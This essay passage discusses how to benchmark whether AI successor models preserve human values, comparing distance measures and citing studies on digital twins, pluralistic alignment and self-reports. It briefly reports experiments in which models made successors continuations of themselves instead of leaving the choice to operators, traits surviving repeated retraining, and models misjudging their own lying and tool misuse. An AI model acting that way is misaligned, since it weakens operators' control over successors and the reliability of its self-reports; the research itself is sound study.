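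Developers' control over AI systems is the strongest reason to expect values to stay stable from one generation to the next, but it also makes AI successors less like children. Parents can't recall a generation of children or choose their values directly. If a few companies can do both with AI systems, the values of the whole population depend on those companies' decisions, and will stay stable only as long as the companies want them to and still control which models come next.

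## Which kind of preservation should a benchmark for AI successors measure?

Anyone who wants to test whether AI successors keep human values must first decide whose values to compare them with. A researcher studying a child can interview both parents. For an AI system, the parent could be its developer, its user, humanity as a whole or the previous model, and each choice leads to a different test.

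### Who is the parent?

Comparing a model with its developer's intentions shows whether training worked, but not how the model compares with anyone else, because a company could succeed perfectly in giving a model its executives' views.

When an AI system acts for one person, the user is the obvious parent. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents that bargain on a user's behalf, for instance over a refund or a medical bill. It starts from a standard statement of American agency law, which requires an agent to be loyal, candid and diligent, stay within its authority, and keep confidences. Its main score counts a negotiation as a success only if the agent reaches the correct outcome without breaching any duty the score covers. None of these duties requires an agent to share its client's values. A lawyer can serve a client whose politics she dislikes, and an AI agent that agrees with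 its user about everything could still reveal the highest price the user would pay.

If humanity is the parent, researchers can compare AI systems with survey results, but they still have to choose a population. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) raises this problem for general systems such as ChatGPT. Australians and Pakistanis, for example, now differ widely over whether children should learn obedience. A model that matched either country would misrepresent the other, and matching their combined answers would misrepresent both.

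The previous model is a parent in a more literal sense when developers train a new model on its output. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the owl experiments on subliminal learning to ten generations, each a fresh copy of the original model trained on number sequences from the one before. The first teacher, which was trained to prefer owls, mentioned them in every test answer. The rate fell to 55.6 percent in the next generation and 21.1 percent in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls. The researchers picked two of their three chains partly because those models produced plenty of usable numbers, so the rates may not be typical. They still show that a trait can survive many rounds of retraining.

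A benchmark that compared each model only with its predecessor could miss a slow drift. If every model differed from the last by 0.05 standard deviations in the same direction, each comparison would show little change, but after ten replacements the total shift would be half a standard deviation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which traces family trees among some two million models on the sharing site Hugging Face, found something similar in other traits. Models often keep their parent's licence, language and task, but when these change, they tend to change in a consistent direction.

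AI systems that help to build their successors may also prefer to make them continuations of themselves. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which ordinary models did this 4 percent of the time and left the successor to the human operator the other 96 percent. Models trained to identify with their model family, a goal or a set of preferences made the successor their own continuation in 43 to 48 percent of cases. If AI systems did this when building real successors, each generation would resemble the last more closely, whether or not either resembled people.

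A record of how developers copied and retrained a model can't show what its successor ought to keep. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) works out how much such a record can establish about whether a characteristic carries over, and deliberately proposes no criterion for succession. A benchmark for human values should therefore treat people as the parent and compare the successor with them, either individually or as a population. Comparisons with the developer's aims and with the previous model are useful additional checks.

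### The pace of human change as a limit

Researchers could require each AI system to match the values of the person it represents, or require the mix of values among AI systems to match the mix in a population. A looser standard would let AI systems differ from people by as much as one human generation has differed from the one before it.

This looser standard holds AI successors to the same terms as children, but it is hard to turn into a number because some human values barely change in a generation while others change by about a standard deviation. A uniform limit of one standard deviation would let AI systems change their views on every subject as fast as Americans changed theirs on same-sex marriage.

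The limit would also have to be set per period of calendar time. Suppose a company replaces its model every year and lets each one differ from the last by half a standard deviation. If all the changes went in the same direction, they would add up to 12.5 standard deviations in 25 years. A limit of one standard deviation per 25-year human generation would allow only 0.04 standard deviations for each yearly replacement.

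Even then, the limit restricts only how far values move, not in which direction. A society that gave up a prejudice would count as having moved just as far as one that returned to it. The pace at which human values change is therefore more useful for reporting the size of a change than for deciding which changes to permit.

### Close pairs and similar populations

Suppose five people hold positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on some value, and each has one AI successor. The successors might hold the same five positions in a different order, like the reshuffled children in the opening example. Each successor might instead be two points above its person, or all five might be at 3.

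Researchers can compare populations using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance between successors and people across all ways of pairing them. On a single scale, this means ranking each group from lowest to highest and pairing those with the same rank.

| | Reshuffled | Shifted by two | All at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successors' positions | 4, 1, 3, 5, 2 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
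| Average distance from own person | 1.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Wasserstein distance between populations | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Gap between the two averages | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Correlation with own person | 0 | 1 | undefined |

The three distances always fall in the same order:

average distance between pairs ≥ Wasserstein distance ≥ gap between averages

The real pairing of people with their successors is one of the possible pairings, so its average distance can't be smaller than the best pairing's. A group's average can't move by two points unless its members move by at least two points on average.

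Close pairs therefore guarantee a similar population. If successors are on average 0.1 points from their own people, the two populations are at most 0.1 points apart. But similar populations can still contain pairs that are far apart. The reshuffled successors are on average 1.6 points from their own people, and in reverse order they would be 2.4 points away. A high correlation doesn't guarantee a similar average, as the shifted group shows.

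A benchmark that scored only the distance between pairs would rank the successors at 3 first, although they have lost all the disagreement among the five people. The small numbers in the example aren't to blame. If opinions follow a bell curve, and successors have the same average and spread as people, then

average pair distance ÷ distance if every successor held the average view = √(2 × (1 - correlation))

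The ratio falls below 1 only when the correlation exceeds .50, so successors who kept the full human range of opinion would need a correlation above .50 with their own people to be closer to them than successors who all held the average view. Most human children would not meet this standard. With a parent-child correlation of .20, which is typical of many attitudes in the 1965 interviews, the ratio is 1.26, so a generation in which everyone held the average opinion would be closer to its parents than the real one was.

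Training AI systems to minimise pair distance would also push them towards the middle. If a developer's information about people correlates with their real opinions at .20, the guesses with the smallest average error have only a fifth of the spread of those opinions. In this case, nothing adds new variation to replace what is lost through regression to the mean.

The guarantee for the population also depends on each person having one successor with equal influence. Suppose the person at 5 can afford six agents and the others have one each. Even if every agent matched its owner exactly, giving a pair distance of 0, six of the ten agents would be at 5, the average would rise from 3 to 4, and the Wasserstein distance would be 1.

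### When an AI system acts for one person

An agent that votes, negotiates or speaks for somebody has to match that person's views. If two people with opposite views received each other's agents by mistake, the overall mix of agents would stay the same, but each agent would argue against the person it represents.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) measured this fit directly in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins" by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, finances and other subjects. Across 19 studies, they then asked 1,784 of these people and their twins new questions, measuring 164 outcomes such as how likely someone would be to share a particular article.

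| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | .748 | .197 |
| Demographic facts only | .746 | .145 |
| Nothing about the person | .734 | .080 |
| Random answers, without a model | .629 | .001 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the person's and the twin's answers, as a fraction of the scale. A model given no information about the person scored almost as well as one given hundreds of their answers, because an answer near the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's. The personal information improved the correlation more, though .197 is still low.

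Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographic facts might both answer 3. Twins with full information might answer 3 and 5, which is the right order but still one point too high each time. The twins varied less than real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and their answers were closer to the generic model's than to those of the people they represented. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics, so a good average can hide poor accuracy for everyone else.

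Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, found a similar pull towards sameness on a public website where AI agents debate for their users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of the user's views, and joins debates while the user is away. Opinions within a debate had an average similarity of .745 when agents wrote from memory alone and .649 when they had interviewed their users on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words. Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and similarity among agents is an indirect measure of how well each represents its user's views. Still, the results suggest that the model's own view of a subject can override the information it has about a user.

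Pair matching also requires deciding what to do when people change. In a questionnaire for *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), participants rate how important it is that an agent changes its mind only when the person it represents would. This is stricter than matching the person's present opinions, because the agent has to respond to new arguments as the person would. The same questionnaire has separate questions on trusting agents to represent individuals and communities, which are different tasks.

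### When AI systems take over institutions

Pair matching makes less sense if AI systems become judges, teachers or civil servants. People don't need a judge who shares all their opinions, but it matters to them whether the courts as a whole contain the range of outlooks found in society. Matching the distribution preserves that range even if no AI system matches a particular person. Sorensen and colleagues add that AI systems should support human diversity because many societies value it for its own sake and exposure to different ideas improves deliberation.

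Successors can have the same distribution of views as the human population even when one of them makes most of the decisions. In the example with ten agents, the person at 5 had six of them. Five successors, one at each position, would give the same result if the one at 5 made 60 percent of the decisions, yet counting successors would show no difference from the human population. A benchmark should therefore weight each system by its influence, such as the number of people it advises or decisions it makes. Influence is harder to measure than the number of systems, particularly if one system writes the rules that the others follow.

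Distribution matching also preserves views that people may later regret. If AI officials had matched American opinion in 1972 and never changed, a large minority of them would still have supported a law against interracial marriage long after the public had abandoned the idea. Sorensen and colleagues note that a single model matched in this way would similarly give a harmful answer as often as people hold it. They suggest that developers could restrict the model to reasonable answers, but then someone has to decide which answers are reasonable.

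Researchers could avoid preserving old prejudices by repeating the survey every year and updating the target. But people who take advice from AI systems may come to agree with them. The distance between the human and AI populations would then shrink because people had moved, and a benchmark that measured only that distance would record an improvement. Researchers need to keep the earlier surveys and report how far each population has moved since they were taken.

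### Should values be preserved at all?

Some people reject preservation as a goal because values can improve. Most Americans are glad that support for laws against interracial marriage disappeared, although this was a large departure from their grandparents' values. An AI population that had to match its predecessors' values could not make that kind of progress.

Hanson has a different reason to doubt that current human values are worth preserving. He argues that many small cultures used to compete, and those with harmful customs tended to die out or copy more successful neighbours. Modern societies are larger, richer and more alike, so a harmful change can spread widely before anything stops it. He points to falling birth rates as an example. If he is right, AI successors that faithfully copied today's values would be copying a culture drifting in a bad direction.

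Both arguments count against making today's average a permanent target, but neither makes measurement pointless. A measure of distance can show that values have changed, and people can then judge whether they endorse the change. If only the successors judge it, almost any change will pass. Carlsmith's question about the ancient Greeks suggests a better test, which is whether the people whose values the successors replaced would accept the change after careful thought.

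Hanson's argument also gives a reason to preserve variation in values even if the average isn't worth keeping. He blames cultural drift on a lack of variety and competition, and a population of nearly identical AI systems would have even less variety. He could reply that competition among AI systems would restore selection, but competition favours whatever spreads best, which may not be anything people value.

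### What existing tests measure

Research on distribution matching mostly concerns the answers of a single language model. In 2024 Sorensen and colleagues defined a model as distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer to a question as often as a chosen population does. They distinguished this from steerable pluralism, the ability to take on a particular perspective on request, which is closer to pair matching. They also gave early evidence that the training used to make models helpful and safe reduces distributional pluralism.

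In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) tested how well models could reproduce the opinions of groups such as Democrats or women. They used the total variation distance, which is the share of people who would have to change their answer for two distributions to match. The best model stated percentages and had an average distance of .226, compared with .363 for guessing that every answer is equally common. When the same model wrote 30 sample answers instead, the distance rose to .325, so it described the range of opinion in a group better than it simulated it. Some of that difference comes from the small number of answers, since even 30 answers drawn from the real group would have a distance of .115.

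The total variation distance counts a slightly different answer the same as an opposite one, so it can rank successors in the reverse order from the Wasserstein distance. In the earlier example, the successors shifted by two have a total variation distance of .4 from the people, and those at 3 have a distance of .8, but the second group is closer by the Wasserstein distance. A benchmark's designers have to decide whether losing the full range of positions is worse than moving everyone in one direction.

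*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets, covering subjects from moral dilemmas to economic choices, to test how well 45 models predict the answers of groups of people. A score of 100 means a perfect match with a group's answers, and 0 means the model did no better than treating every answer as equally likely. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Newer models may do better, since larger models generally scored higher, but training them to follow instructions may hold them back on divisive questions. This training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but the benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and scores fell on the most divisive questions. Models also predicted stated opinions better than choices such as risky gambles.

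In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared models' advice with people's judgments. They wrote 2,262 realistic dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and asked ten people per dilemma which action was better. In one dilemma, a manager asked whether to admit to his worried team that he too feared layoffs. Ninety percent of people said he should hide it, but Claude Sonnet 4 told him to admit it. Of the 25 models tested, even some of the strongest went against a clear human consensus in 15 to 20 percent of cases.

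The models differed most from people where people disagreed with each other. When humans split evenly, a model asked repeatedly gave its more common answer more than 91 percent of the time on average. Single answers from ten models of different families agreed more than 83 percent of the time. Ten coin tosses would agree about 62 percent of the time, so the models were far more uniform than an evenly divided public. Taubenfeld and colleagues present the human distribution as a diagnostic, not a target, because they don't think an assistant should necessarily draw its advice at random from public opinion.

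Developers can train models to match a distribution more closely. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model on American survey results and reduced its average Wasserstein distance from .22 to .13 on questions outside its training data. The study used only one model, which lost some of its creative ability after Jo trained it to match answers from the game show *Family Feud*.

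All these tests compare distributions one question at a time, so they don't measure how each person's opinions fit together. Suppose half the public says yes to two questions and the other half says no to both. A model that answered each question at random would match the public on each, but only half of its pairs of answers would be combinations that real people hold. A population of successors needs stable members who disagree with each other, whereas a single model that gives varied answers may have no consistent view. To test a population, researchers would have to question the same AI systems repeatedly on many subjects and compare whole sets of answers.

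### Do a model's answers predict its conduct?

Survey answers are easy to collect from AI systems, but they predict conduct poorly. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, which covered conduct such as lying under pressure and misusing tools. They then asked each model how often it would behave that way in different situations. The predictions correlated with the model's real behaviour at only .04. The correlation rose to .24 when the researchers showed the models the exact test questions, but it was .28 when they asked about capable AI agents in general. The predictions seem to contain some information about how AI systems behave in general, but little about the particular model making them.

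Asking models about their values predicted their conduct no better. When Blandfort and Pawar described situations as conflicts between a model's stated values, its answers correlated with its conduct at .09. Models also reported less harmful behaviour for themselves than they predicted for AI agents in general. The average behaviour of other models was the best predictor of a model's conduct, with a correlation of .53.

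Taubenfeld and colleagues found the same gap in advice. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet on dilemmas that divided people, most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a weak match between declared values and the values acted on in both people and models, though people varied much more than models did.

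A benchmark should therefore score what AI systems advise and decide in realistic cases, with questionnaires only as a supplement. Test cases need to include situations where different values lead to different decisions, because even the right decisions can come from the wrong values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined whether models follow an organisation's own way of making decisions. In one field, models that differed greatly on this measure reached similarly accurate results, so checking the results alone would not have revealed which values a model was applying.

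### Five measures

No single score covers everything people might want to preserve, so a benchmark should report several. The table shows four measures for the three groups of successors.

| Measure | Reshuffled | Shifted by two | All at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the average | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Spread, compared with people's | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Human positions that survive | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
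| Average distance from own person (from a random person) | 1.6 (1.6) | 2 (2.32) | 1.2 (1.2) |

Researchers should weight the top three by each system's influence. They should also report the shift in the average per year, measured against both a fixed starting date and the latest survey. Minority positions need their own measure because a population can lose a small group entirely while keeping its average and most of its spread. With real data, researchers could list every position that at least 5 percent of people hold and check how common each is among AI systems.

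The bottom row applies only where an AI system represents somebody. It compares each successor with random people as well as its own person, which removes the advantage of staying in the middle. The successors at 3 and the reshuffled successors are no closer to their own people than to anyone else. Only the shifted successors show any individual fit. They are 0.32 points closer to their own people than to random people, whereas exact copies would be 1.6 points closer. Researchers should report this figure separately for different social groups, since the digital twins represented some people better than others.

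The fifth measure is response to correction, which needs a test over time. Habermolt already lets users edit or withdraw what their agents have written, and emails them each week about an action they may want to check. A benchmark could have people correct a sample of an AI system's decisions and then give the system new cases of the same kind. It would record how often the system applied the correction, how long the change took, and whether the next model kept it. Researchers would have to repeat the other four measures afterwards, because Jo's experiment suggests that training a model on one thing can change other things unpredictably. For AI systems that run institutions, the equivalent test is whether their decisions change when the public votes for something different.
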